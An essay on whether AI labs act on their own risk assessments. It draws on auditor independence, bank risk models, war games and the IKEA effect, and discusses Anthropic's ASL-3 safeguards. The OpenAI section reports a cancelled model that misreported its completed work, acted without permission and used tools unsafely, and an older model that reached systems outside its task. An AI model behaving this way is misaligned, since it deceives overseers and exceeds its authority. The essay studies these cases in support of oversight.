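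However, the banks charged at least as much interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests that someone there knew the risk was higher. An organization can apparently use a sound estimate for one purpose and report a lower one for another. If a lab's risk report understated a risk, executives who had talked to the specialists might still know it was higher, but a board that relied on the report would be misled.

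Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a related pattern in US regulatory data from 2010 to 2013. For large loans that several banks had made together, they compared each bank's estimate of the borrower's default risk with the median estimate for the same loan. Among the fifteen banks that supplied estimates, those with less capital tended to report lower risk. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between banks with little capital and those with ample capital reached about one percentage point, compared with an average estimate of 2.5 percent in the sample.

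The link with low capital remained when Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, so it probably does not just reflect some banks being more relaxed about risk. It was also stronger for loans to private companies, about which less information is public. The study compares banks' estimates with each other, not with actual defaults, so it shows bias relative to other banks but not whether the estimates were wrong. The finding about private companies is still worrying for AI, because outsiders know far less about an unreleased model than about most borrowers.

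The German case also shows the risk of relying on review. Supervisors examined the models before banks could use them and held back those they found unsatisfactory, yet the estimates were still too low. Many banks had designed more than 100 models of their own, with thousands of parameters. An outside reviewer of a lab's safety case is in a similar position to those supervisors, because the lab has already made most of the choices that affect its conclusions.

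In a later review of such rules, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) concluded that greater distance between banks and supervisors limits the banks' discretion. They also saw advantages in simpler rules, such as the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets without using the bank's risk estimates. The nearest equivalent at a lab is a fixed threshold.

### Outside is not the same as independent

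The auditors under Gujarat's old arrangement were outsiders who worked for separate firms, held state certificates and could not keep one client for more than three years in a row. They still produced false reports, and some of the same firms reported much more honestly once the plants they audited no longer chose or paid them.

An assessor whom a company does not employ is outside it, but is independent only if the company cannot reward or punish them for their conclusions. Fees are the obvious reward, but future contracts, access to the next model and permission to publish can also be rewards.

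Credit ratings are another example. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. Their ratings differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Some insiders are also more independent than others. In another study that Duflo and colleagues cite, Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team. A lab might therefore improve its threat models by assigning them to staff whose pay and promotion do not depend on product launches. Brundage and colleagues, however, regard even a company's internal audit department as too close to the company to give credible assurance on its own.

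Most outside assessors of frontier models are only partly independent by this standard. According to Brundage and colleagues, their funding comes from philanthropy and the labs themselves. The labs take part voluntarily and have considerable influence over the terms, so an assessor who hopes for access to the next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently.

Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no shares in the lab they audit, that fees not depend on the findings, and that people wait before moving between auditors and labs. Some of the usual protections will be hard to apply. In other industries, rules often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once a single client provides 10 or 15 percent of its annual fees, but there are so few frontier labs that an auditor specializing in them could hardly stay below that threshold.

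Having assessors paid by insurers, by a regulator or from an industry levy would be closer to Gujarat's central fund. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well they work. Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which someone other than the audited company hired the auditor, so a lab that let someone else choose and pay its assessors would be doing something unusual in any industry.

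### What nobody can remeasure

Like the plants and banks, labs lose money when an assessment is unfavorable, and they have far more information than anyone checking them. Whoever writes the assessment can also aim for a result just below a threshold, as happened with the legal limit in Gujarat.

But the trial depended on someone being able to find the correct answer. An engineering college could return to a plant within a couple of weeks and measure the same pollutants in the same places. A bank's supervisor could wait a year and count the defaults. Nobody can remeasure the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, so a lab or regulator can't pay assessors for estimating it accurately. By the time events showed that an estimate was too low, it would be too late for the warning to help.

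Outsiders can still check some of the facts that go into the estimate. They can repeat a test of what a model can do, or find out whether a safeguard exists and works as the lab described. Brundage and colleagues also suggest tracking a lab's computing power, which is technically difficult but could reveal a large model the lab had not disclosed. They complain that labs often describe their safeguards too vaguely for anyone to verify. Even when all the facts are confirmed, someone has to judge from them how likely a disaster is, and a conflict of interest can do the most damage there because nobody can prove the judgment wrong.

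Plosser and Santos's method is a partial substitute because it doesn't require any defaults. Several assessors with different stakes could estimate the risk posed by the same model without seeing each other's answers. If the lab's own staff always gave the lowest estimate, that would be a reason for suspicion even if no catastrophe had occurred, though it wouldn't prove who was right. Plosser and Santos warn that banks expecting such comparisons may report what they think other banks will report.

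The studies are also limited as evidence about authorship because neither the auditors nor the banks had to identify hazards themselves. The rules specified which pollutants Gujarat's auditors had to measure, and German banks knew that the hazard was default. At a lab, much of an author's power comes from choosing the scenarios. The studies are therefore evidence that a conflict of interest distorts how people rate a known hazard, which is only half of N. Because outsiders bring fresh perspectives and other kinds of expertise, Brundage and colleagues also expect them to notice more hazards. That is plausible, but the audit and loan studies can't confirm it.

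Authors independent of the lab can also produce inaccurate estimates. An outsider loses nothing when a release is delayed, and one whose reputation or funding depends on finding dangers has a reason to exaggerate them. In Gujarat, the colleges' measurements could have exposed auditors who overstated pollution as easily as those who understated it. Without a similar check on estimates of AI risk, replacing the lab's authors with outsiders could replace one bias with another.

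### Access without control of the text

The main objection to outside authors is that they don't know the system well enough. A lab's staff have watched a model develop, know which safeguards they trust least and have some idea of what the company will build next. Brundage and colleagues accept much of this. They say outside assessors usually cannot see a lab's internal processes or the AI systems it uses only within the company. Labs also withhold details of their biological and chemical threat models, partly because publishing them could help an attacker. An outsider relying on public information might therefore focus on the wrong danger, even when writing in good faith.

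Duflo and colleagues suggest that assigning an auditor for more than a year may be better when learning about a client takes a lot of effort, as in financial accounting. But a longer assignment also gives the auditor and client more time to become close.

Supporters of outside authorship reply that a lab can share what it knows without deciding what the outsider writes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff, read meeting notes and internal risk assessments, and test versions of a model without its safety guardrails. To protect secrets, auditors could work on the lab's premises or use monitored devices, with penalties for leaks. Companies planning a merger already do something similar when they let a separate "clean team" examine confidential information. The lab could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. If it refused access without a good reason, the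 auditor would count the refusal against it.

Some labs share part of this information. METR, for example, has read the unredacted version of a lab's safety document and said publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. But Brundage and colleagues place current best practice at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. They judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the lab only at the highest. For now, an outside author has to accept some of the lab's claims without being able to verify them.

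Expertise is also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at the specialized organizations that assess the safety of frontier AI from outside. Some of the best-qualified candidates for this work used to work at a lab and still own shares in it. The proposed compromise is to let recent employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no financial stake in the lab.

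Letting the lab correct errors could give it back some influence over the assessment. If an auditor writes that the lab would need months to fix a weakness and the lab replies that it would need weeks, it is hard to tell whether the lab is correcting a fact or disputing a conclusion. Publishing the lab's objections beside the original text would at least let readers judge.

The reply is weakest on who controls access. In Gujarat, a plant that failed to submit an audit risked being closed and losing its water and electricity, although about three in ten plants still submitted none in a given year. A lab usually lets outsiders in by choice and can decline to invite them back. Even an outsider with full control of the text may therefore be influenced by wanting to be invited back.

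## The case that authority and incentives matter more than authorship

An outside assessor who relies on the lab to invite them back cannot stop a release, no matter how freely they can write. People who emphasize authority and incentives think most other people who write risk scenarios can't stop one either. In their view, a lab's decision depends on who has the authority to block a release, what the lab would lose by delaying it, and what rule the lab set before anyone saw the test results.

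In N × A, authorship could still affect whether the lab notices a hazard (N), but A would depend on incentives and authority. An executive who had spent weeks on a threat model would lose as much from a delay as one who had skimmed the summary. If an enforceable rule required a stop, even an executive who had never opened the threat model would have to comply. Similarly, the worst polluters in Gujarat cut emissions after audits they had no part in writing.

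Incentives can affect the rules themselves. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a line in OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework that allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". A rival's launch also increases the pressure on OpenAI to release its own system, so the requirements can weaken just when the company would most want to break them.

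### Procedures that leave the work unchanged

When a procedure has no hold over the work it is supposed to govern, sociologists say the two are "decoupled". In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that many organizations adopt formal structures because the society around them expects it, whether or not the structures help. Conforming to these expectations, which they called "myths", brings an organization legitimacy and resources and makes it more likely to survive. But the structure may get in the way of the work, so the organization keeps the procedure for outsiders to see while its staff carry on as before. Managers avoid close inspection and rely on confidence and good faith.

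In a lab with a decoupled safety process, specialists might write excellent threat models and a committee might review them, but the company would still release each model on the date its product managers had chosen. This could happen without anyone lying, and even if executives attended the scenario workshops. Decoupling is therefore as much of a problem for proposals to involve decision-makers as for proposals to use outside authors, because either arrangement could leave release decisions unchanged.

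Boxenbaum's *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* explains that the theory also predicts that organizations facing the same expectations will grow more alike. After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, other leading AI companies released their own versions. They might have done so because the idea was good or because a respectable lab was now expected to have such a policy, so the policies' similarity is not evidence that they bind anyone.

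A fairer test of whether a procedure is decoupled from decisions is to find cases where it produced an unwelcome result and check whether the organization changed a plan it cared about. Without such a test, any ignored procedure can be called decoupled after the fact.

### Exercises with powerful players

If taking part in a scenario were enough to change decisions, it should have done so in Washington in 1964. The Pentagon's Joint Staff ran a series of war games about Vietnam, the Sigma games, between 1962 and 1967. Sigma II took place in the late summer of 1964, a few months before the United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam. The players included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, John McCone, the director of the CIA, and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) reports that General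 Earle Wheeler, one of the country's most senior officers, led the team that played North Vietnam.

According to the defense website War on the Rocks, the series found that bombing alone would not win the war and that the United States would not be able to control how the conflict escalated. The Hoover Institution credits the games with predicting even the dates when the bombing started and marines landed at Da Nang, though this may be less remarkable because the Joint Staff presumably knew the military's plans. Yet the Hoover Institution finds "little evidence" that the games influenced policy, and Kempster wrote that President Lyndon Johnson and other leaders ignored the findings of SIGMA II.

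So N was high and A was close to zero, even though some of the most powerful people in the government had worked through the scenario. On the authority view, this was because Bundy and the generals could advise on bombing, but only Johnson could order or refuse it, and he was not one of the players. A bad result in the game also did not oblige anyone to revise a plan. The Joint Staff had prepared the scenario, so the case is weak evidence about what would have happened if the players had written it.

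The games may look more prophetic now than they did then. A CIA officer complained that at Sigma I-64, an earlier game for working-level officials, players widely shared "facile assumptions" that attacking the North would weaken its support for the war in the South. Kempster's detailed 1985 account of SIGMA II came from the official who had run it, and he had an obvious reason to remember it as a warning. Outside authors had little more influence on the same government. In *How Could Vietnam Happen*, Thomson (1968) recalled that policymakers did not begin to accept the split between China and the Soviet Union until early 1962, though outside analysts had reported it much earlier.

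In 2016, Britain's central government ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a severe flu pandemic. The final report concluded that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Peters, in *Lloyd*, reported evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the government kept the lessons secret from local councils, which would have faced heavy demands in a pandemic. Some of the people who needed to act on the findings therefore never learned of them.

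Officials recorded the lessons and the progress made on them, but that did not mean they carried the lessons out. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024) follows a discussion of the value of pandemic exercises with a section headed "A lack of action". Cygnus is therefore a more complicated failure than SIGMA II, since acting on it did not require anyone to abandon a war. But preparations for a pandemic compete for money and attention with more immediate problems, and a minister who neglects them will usually have left office before the neglect matters.

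The Inquiry's remedies fit the view that authority and incentives matter more than authorship. Its recommendations include holding a regular UK-wide pandemic exercise and publishing the findings each time, and the UK Government (2025) has issued updates on both. If the findings are public, outsiders can ask ministers why they have not acted on them, which puts pressure on ministers to act without changing who writes the scenario.

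The usual counterexample is Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game about a nuclear conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union. As the story is often told, senior leaders took part, including the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, limited nuclear strikes escalated into all-out war, and Washington then lost interest in fighting a limited nuclear war. If this is true, a decision-maker worked through a scenario and gave up a policy of his own. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* reports that in March 1982, the year before the game, Weinberger signed a classified guidance document that embraced preparing for a long nuclear war, and that in May President Ronald Reagan signed a directive to develop the capability for one.

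The evidence that Proud Prophet changed policy is thin. Another of Reagan's directives, signed on January 17, 1983, months before the game, stressed deterrence, so any later emphasis on deterring a war rather than fighting one had at least begun by then. To credit the game, a historian would need a later version of the guidance that dropped the idea and a record of someone citing the game as the reason. Players' memories are a poor substitute, because a dramatic game is easier to remember than a year of budget meetings. War Room, the Army War College's online journal, still draws on Proud Prophet for lessons about how a nuclear war could unfold, so the game may well have taught people something about escalation without changing the policy.

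### Anthropic's stricter safeguards

AI labs offer better evidence because they publish some of their rules before they have to apply them. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it had never used before. The protections included more than 100 security controls to make the model harder to steal. They also included classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor requests and answers and block a narrow range of dangerous information, at first only about biological weapons.

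The company's policy at the time required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also required them for any model that Anthropic had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" that threshold. This second condition meant that Anthropic had to apply the protections even when it was unsure. Without it, executives could have objected that nobody had shown Opus 4 to be dangerous.

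Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold not to need ASL-3 protections, but had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic therefore decided to apply the protections to its next, most advanced model even if nobody had established that it needed them. Opus 4 then did clearly better on some tests, and some external red teams reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, and kept the option of removing the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

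At the same time, the company released a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, whose improvements were more modest, and left it under the older protections. The same executives released both models under the same policy and faced the same competitors. The models differed in their test results, and Anthropic treated them differently, as its policy prescribed. If executives had acted from a general wish to look careful, or from attachment to a threat model they had helped to write, they would have had some reason to apply the newer protections to both. But those protections use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests, so Anthropic also had a commercial reason not to apply them more widely than it had to.

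It is not clear how far Anthropic's policy forced its decision to apply the higher protections to Opus 4. Anthropic described the step as a precaution that the policy allowed. Yet by its own summary, the policy required those protections whenever the company had not determined that a model was far enough below the threshold, and it had not determined this for Opus 4. Either way, the written standard gave staff a reason to start building the protections early and a name for what they were building. The early start also made it easier to comply, because Anthropic could follow its policy and still release the model. The case therefore shows that a lab will pay for safeguards under its own rule, but not that it would give up a launch.

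Authorship had more influence on what the safeguards covered. Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists from Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere, who stressed that a model would add to the risk mostly by helping someone repeatedly over a long period, so the company aimed its protections at extended help rather than at single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic might have built different classifiers with different advisers, but there is no sign in its account that it acted because its executives had helped to write the scenarios.

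### OpenAI's canceled model

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, had reported earlier that day that the company planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was less consistently honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

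The model was also better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. The unauthorized behavior may therefore have been closely related to the persistence that made the model attractive, and a company in a hurry could have accepted the behavior to keep the persistence.

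This decision ranks at the top of the ladder of changes because OpenAI had a planned date, received a warning and dropped the plan. OpenAI also had a standard to appeal to. On August 18 it had announced that it required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training and needed a broader approach than its Preparedness Framework. By September 1 it had raised its alignment thresholds in response to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation with the predecessor model, GPT-6 Astra, that a model must pass before staff can use it internally.

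However, the posts of August 18 and September 1 do not say what results a model needs for release. Jain said only that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships and that this one "didn't quite meet" it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company set the bar before it saw the results. The real standard may have been the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach systems outside its task in 56 percent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, so replacing it a month later with a model that was worse at staying within its instructions would have been awkward.

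Commercial pressure explains less of OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra than one might expect, because canceling it cost the company unusually little. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, noted that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. Customers already had a new flagship, and GPT-6.2 followed later in the year.

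Releasing the model, on the other hand, could have hurt OpenAI politically. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* reports that an OpenAI system had accessed Australia's health database, and that chief executive Sam Altman had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower development. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Political pressure had already been building. TechSpot reported that OpenAI announced its August slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action against companies that failed to slow down. A launch followed by another incident would have embarrassed Altman in front of the people best placed to regulate OpenAI.

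The staff's authorship probably matters most for N, because there would have been no warning without the researchers who ran the tests and raised the concerns. But Zeff and Beaumont both credit the warning to the researchers, so their accounts don't support the idea that OpenAI's leaders acted because they had helped to write it.

A standard set beforehand best explains the ASL-3 decision, mainly because of the contrast with Sonnet 4. The OpenAI case is harder to interpret. The standard was stricter and OpenAI had little to lose by waiting, which both favored cancellation, and one decision isn't enough to tell how much each mattered. We would learn more from seeing what OpenAI does when a model narrowly fails the same tests just after a rival's launch and without political scrutiny.

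Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for canceling GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company should not be the one to make that decision. This follows from the authority view, because the same people who canceled the model could have released it, and an evaluator such as METR could only have objected.

### Who wrote the rules

A defender of authorship can accept most of this and answer that people also had to write the standards. Someone at Anthropic had to decide that protections would apply in cases of doubt, and the company's leaders had to accept that. At OpenAI, someone had to decide that dishonesty about completed work was a reason not to release a model. If involvement makes people more willing to act on a danger, the effect might come when they make the rule, months before anyone applies it.

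This is plausible partly because of timing. Executives who agree to a threshold don't yet know which launch it will affect, so agreeing is easy. They can think about the danger before they have promised a release date to customers or investors. Once the rule is public, breaking it is embarrassing, which gives the company an incentive to follow it. An executive's afternoon might therefore be better spent on the wording of a threshold than on the risk report for a finished model.

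There are signs that OpenAI's leaders took part at that stage. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI considered its original framework obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research, told reporters, "We have put in place requirements and expectations for safe development." Her "we" may mean only the company. But if research leaders helped write the requirements that delayed their work, OpenAI came closer to shared authorship in August than the accounts of September's cancellation suggest.

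People who can write a rule can usually rewrite it. OpenAI made its standards stricter in August 2026, but it had already reserved the right in its 2025 framework to adjust them in response to a rival. The day news of ASL-3 broke, a critic stressed in a post titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* that such policies were voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules for frontier models. A decision-maker's influence over the rules could therefore make a lab more committed to them or make them easier for it to avoid.

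Neither lab decision shows whether authorship works in this way, because each company had written the rule it followed. A better test would be a rule that someone else wrote, such as a legal duty, or one still in force after the executives who accepted it had left. If new leaders gave up a launch as readily as the old ones under the same rule, with as much to lose, that would suggest that the rule itself had led to the earlier decisions. If they began looking for exceptions, having helped to write the rule would seem to matter.

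## Does helping to make something lead people to act on it?

If helping to write a rule or a scenario makes executives more willing to act on it, the most likely reason is the ownership effect. This explanation assumes that people value what they help make and that they act on what they value. The second assumption is weaker, because an executive could value a threat model and still release the AI model on the planned date. Psychologists have good evidence for the first assumption, at least with small objects. Researchers have studied the second in workplaces since the 1940s, with mixed results.

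### Bids for boxes, paper cranes and toy bricks

Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011), in *The IKEA effect*, studied 52 people at an American university. They asked some to assemble a plain storage box and gave the rest an identical box already assembled. Everyone then bid for their box. The researchers drew a random price, and anyone whose bid was at least that high bought the box at that price, so nobody gained by bidding more or less than the box was worth to them. Builders bid 78 cents on average, 63 percent more than the 48 cents the others bid.

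The next experiment, with 106 people, compared amateurs with experts. Volunteers who folded a paper frog or crane bid 23 cents for their own work, while other people bid 5 cents for the same pieces. Another group bid 27 cents for origami by experienced folders, which was not significantly more than the amateurs bid for theirs. The amateurs' bids apparently reflected more than fondness, because 14 more students, who bid 19 cents for their own origami, predicted that fellow students would bid 21. This is worse for a lab than sentimental attachment, because an executive can allow for a fondness they know about but will see nothing to correct if they think their own draft is as good as the specialists' version.

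People bid less for their own work when it had been taken apart or left unfinished. In a third experiment, 118 students worked in pairs with small Lego sets, and each bid against their partner for both sets. Students who had built their set bid 84 cents for it and 42 cents for their partner's. Those who had built their set and then taken it apart could have rebuilt it in minutes, but they bid 43 cents for it and 29 cents for their partner's, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the last experiment, with 39 people, those who finished a box bid $1.46 for it, and those who had to stop two steps early bid 59 cents.

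A workshop that ends with an unfinished threat model may therefore create little attachment to it. Labs also keep revising their threat models as new AI models arrive, so the work is rarely finished. Norton and colleagues add that when many people contribute to something, each may feel less ownership of it, though they did not test this. If so, a chief executive may feel little ownership of a risk report with dozens of contributors.

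The samples were small, so the exact premiums are uncertain, but later work found the same pattern. In *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect*, Mochon, Norton and Ariely (2012) found that people bid $1.20 for a Lego car they had built and 57 cents for one that came assembled. A different team's study, *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017), also supported the effect.

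A bid is a real choice, but the bidder only chooses to keep the object. An executive who acts on a threat model has to give up something else because of it, and none of these experiments measured whether people would do that.

### The pajama factory

Studies of participation at work come closer to answering this question, because researchers could see what people did afterwards. In the best-known study, which Lester Coch and John French published in 1948, managers at a pajama factory in Marion, Virginia, changed how some workers did their jobs and cut their pay per piece. *Democracy and worker representation in the management of change* (Desmond and Wilson, 2018) reconstructs what happened.

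Managers told a control group of 18 pressers that competition made the change necessary, and let them ask questions. A second group of 13 folders chose representatives to help design the new jobs and set production rates. In two more groups, of 8 and 7 workers, everybody took part in the design.

The pressers held back production and filed grievances, and 17 percent of them (three people) left within 40 days. Learn2Reinvent's *What One Pajama Factory Story Can Teach Us About Resistance to Change* (2019), a consultancy's retelling, reports that their output stayed at about two thirds of its former level for 30 days. Coch and French found that the more fully a group had taken part, the sooner it reached the new targets. About two and a half months later, they brought 13 of the pressers back together for a job of similar difficulty and let all of them take part in planning it. This time the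 pressers quickly reached the desired efficiency.

Here participation seems to have changed what people did, somewhat to their own disadvantage. But the pressers were an odd control group. The groups did different work, and Kurt Lewin, the psychologist who oversaw the factory's research until he died in 1947, had already described the pressers as limiting themselves to 50 units a day and turning on a colleague who produced more.

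The participating groups also received different information. Managers showed them two garments and said the one made in 1946 had sold for twice as much as the one made in 1947. Desmond and Wilson point out that consumer prices rose 17 percent between June 1946 and March 1947, and that a union official would have found no evidence of a general fall in prices. The workers may have cooperated because the managers' example convinced them, whether or not it was representative. Later versions of the experiment, run with the union's knowledge at other plants of the same company and in Norway, were less successful.

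The workers could decide how to carry out the cut but had no say in whether to make it. William Gomberg, an official of their union, said the union had not known about the experiment. The factory's owner called that claim improbable. Desmond and Wilson read the study as a warning about managers who use participation to win consent to their own goals. Executives at a lab could use the same technique to win safety staff's support for a launch.

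### Goals that people set and goals that they receive

*The Effects of Participation and Goal Difficulty on Performance*, by Latham, Steele and Saari, tested whether people work harder because they helped to set a goal or because of how hard the goal is. Some people helped to set their own goals, and others were assigned goals by the experimenters. One of the assigned groups received goals drawn at random from the hardest quarter of those that people had helped to set. People with hard assigned goals outperformed people who had helped to set easier ones. When the goals were equally hard, helping to set them made no difference to performance.

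If thresholds work like goals, a threshold's strictness matters more than whether executives helped set it. Their involvement could even do harm if they use their influence to get a looser one.

Unlike Gary Latham, Miriam Erez, another psychologist, had found that people did worse with assigned goals than with goals they helped set. The two settled the dispute by designing experiments together, with Edwin Locke as mediator. In 1988 the three reported that much of the disagreement came from how experimenters had delivered the assigned goals. Latham's had explained the reasons for the goals, while Erez's had only told people what to do. Once people heard the reasons, participation added little.

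The wider research on participation is also discouraging. Together, eleven reviews published by the mid-1990s indicate that participation does affect performance and satisfaction, but that the average effects are so small that their practical importance is doubtful. *A meta analytic review of the productivity and satisfaction* (1994) compared democratic with autocratic leaders. Groups with democratic leaders were moderately more satisfied, but there was no overall link with productivity, which is close to people liking a process without acting on it. A link with productivity did appear when the analysis took account of the setting and the complexity of the task.

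An exception is quality circles, small groups of employees who meet regularly to find and fix problems in their own work. *Effects of Participation in Decision Making on Performance and Employee Attitudes* (2007) combined 36 studies of them and found a moderate effect on performance but only a small one on attitudes, so the performance gain probably came from what the members knew about the work. By that logic, a lab should involve executives where they know something the specialists do not, such as which projects the company could postpone or what a delay would cost.

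### How far an outside estimate moves a judgment

Executives who don't help write a risk estimate have to rely on someone else's, and people tend to give other people's estimates too little weight. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this "egocentric discounting". A later paper, *Seeking advice*, describes it as the most consistent finding in research on how people use advice.

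Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, measured it with 30 students, who guessed the dates of 15 historical events. They then saw each question again with their own guess beside that of another student, drawn at random from a pool of 50, and gave a final answer. They earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average, so they had a reason to use the advice well. Yaniv calculated how far each student moved toward the adviser:

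**Weight of advice = |final − initial| ÷ |advice − initial|**

A weight of 0 means the student ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. The average weight was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5.

One of Yaniv's sample questions is when the Suez Canal opened. Suppose a student guesses 1905 and the adviser says 1830. Giving the advice a weight of 0.27 moves the student about 20 of the 75 years between them, to 1885. The canal opened in 1869, so the student is still 16 years off. Averaging the two guesses would have given 1867 or 1868. Averaging works unusually well here because the guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth, but *Seeking advice* reports that it is usually the best strategy.

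The average weight people give to advice is higher in the research as a whole, and it depends on how good the adviser seems. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. People moved 32 percent of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 percent when it was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested high quality.

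Differences of that size could determine whether a lab delays a release. For example, if a lab would delay when the chance of a serious safeguard failure is 5 percent or more, it would go ahead based on an executive's estimate of 1 percent but delay based on an outside evaluator's estimate of 10 percent.

| Weight on the evaluator's estimate | Executive's revised estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
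| 0.27 (Yaniv's students) | 3.4 percent | Release |
| 0.32 (low-quality adviser, Bailey and colleagues) | 3.9 percent | Release |
| 0.37 (neutral description) | 4.3 percent | Release |
| 0.48 (high-quality adviser) | 5.3 percent | Delay |
| 0.50 (equal weight) | 5.5 percent | Delay |

The table may overstate the evaluator's influence. Yaniv found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own opinion, and the evaluator's estimate is ten times the executive's. More knowledgeable people also discounted advice more. The averages also include many people who chose one estimate or the other instead of compromising, so some executives would stay at 1 percent.

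Yaniv's explanation is that people can recall the reasons for their own opinion but do not know the adviser's. If so, an evaluator who explains their reasoning in detail should change an executive's opinion more than one who gives only a number, even if the executive writes nothing.

Discounting advice can also be sensible. The thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that people bring habits from ordinary life, where trusting too much can have very bad results. Yaniv's advisers were fellow students, so participants had no general reason to trust them less than themselves. But an outside evaluator often knows less about a model than the lab does, so an executive may be right to give the evaluator's estimate less than half the weight.

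This research favors the lab's own specialists over outsiders less than it might seem to, because an executive receives estimates from either group as someone else's advice. The executive may listen more to the lab's specialists because their record is familiar.

### Pride, information, commitment and fairness

Researchers have proposed several reasons why taking part might change what people do, and each would lead a lab to involve its executives in a different way.

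Mochon and colleagues argue that people value what they build because they are proud of it. People who had built the Lego car were prouder of it and keener to show it off, and once the researchers controlled for this, building no longer had a significant effect on the bids. Better mood did not explain the difference. In another experiment, people who had just written about their most important value paid a smaller premium for a box they had built, presumably because they had less need to prove themselves. That result only just reached statistical significance. If it holds, the effect may be weak in chief executives, who have plenty of other evidence of their competence. The 2017 replication instead points to psychological ownership, the feeling that a thing is "mine", so the mechanism is unsettled even for simple objects.

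Another possible explanation is that people learn something by taking part. An executive who works through an attack step by step may understand for the first time why a safeguard matters. If so, a long question session with the specialists should work almost as well as writing the text together. Learning cannot explain everything, since the students who took their Lego sets apart had handled them longer than the others and bid less. But it is consistent with the evidence from the quality circles, and it could explain part of what happened at the pajama factory.

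Helping to make something could commit people to acting on it even if they learn nothing new. People who have put effort into something or taken a public position on it want to act consistently with that later. Norton and colleagues trace the idea to research on "effort justification", including a 1959 experiment in which women went through a severe initiation, a mild one or none before joining a discussion group. They note that every woman got in, so the experiment couldn't show whether effort alone was enough. For a lab, the commitment explanation suggests that having an executive publicly endorse a threshold before test results arrive matters more than having the executive draft it.

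Finally, people may accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they think the process was fair. The joint experiments of 1988 fit this explanation as well as the one based on information, because someone who hears the reasons for a goal both learns more and feels more respected. But fairness matters most to people who have to live with others' decisions. A fair process could help a product team accept a six-week delay. The chief executive deciding whether to impose that delay has no one else's decision to accept, unless the board or a regulator is threatening to impose it first.

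### Attachment to a wrong scenario

Pride, commitment and a sense of fairness can make people act on a scenario even if it is wrong. The amateur folders valued their own poor origami about as highly as other people valued expert work. Norton and colleagues suspect the same happens with expensive things. They imagine a homeowner who lays a brick path by hand and thinks it has raised the value of the house, while buyers see only a badly laid path.

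Suppose executives help write a threat model that assumes only trained biologists could misuse an AI model, and so puts the risk at 1 percent. Outsiders then report that beginners get surprisingly far with it and put the risk at 10 percent. The executives can now recall their own reasons for the lower estimate and feel better informed than before, and the outsiders' estimate is far from theirs. In Yaniv's experiments, people tended to discount advice more when they knew more and when the advice was further from their own estimate. If working on the threat model lowered the weight the executives gave to the outsiders' estimate from 0.37 to 0.27, their revised estimate would be 3.4 percent instead of 4.3 percent.

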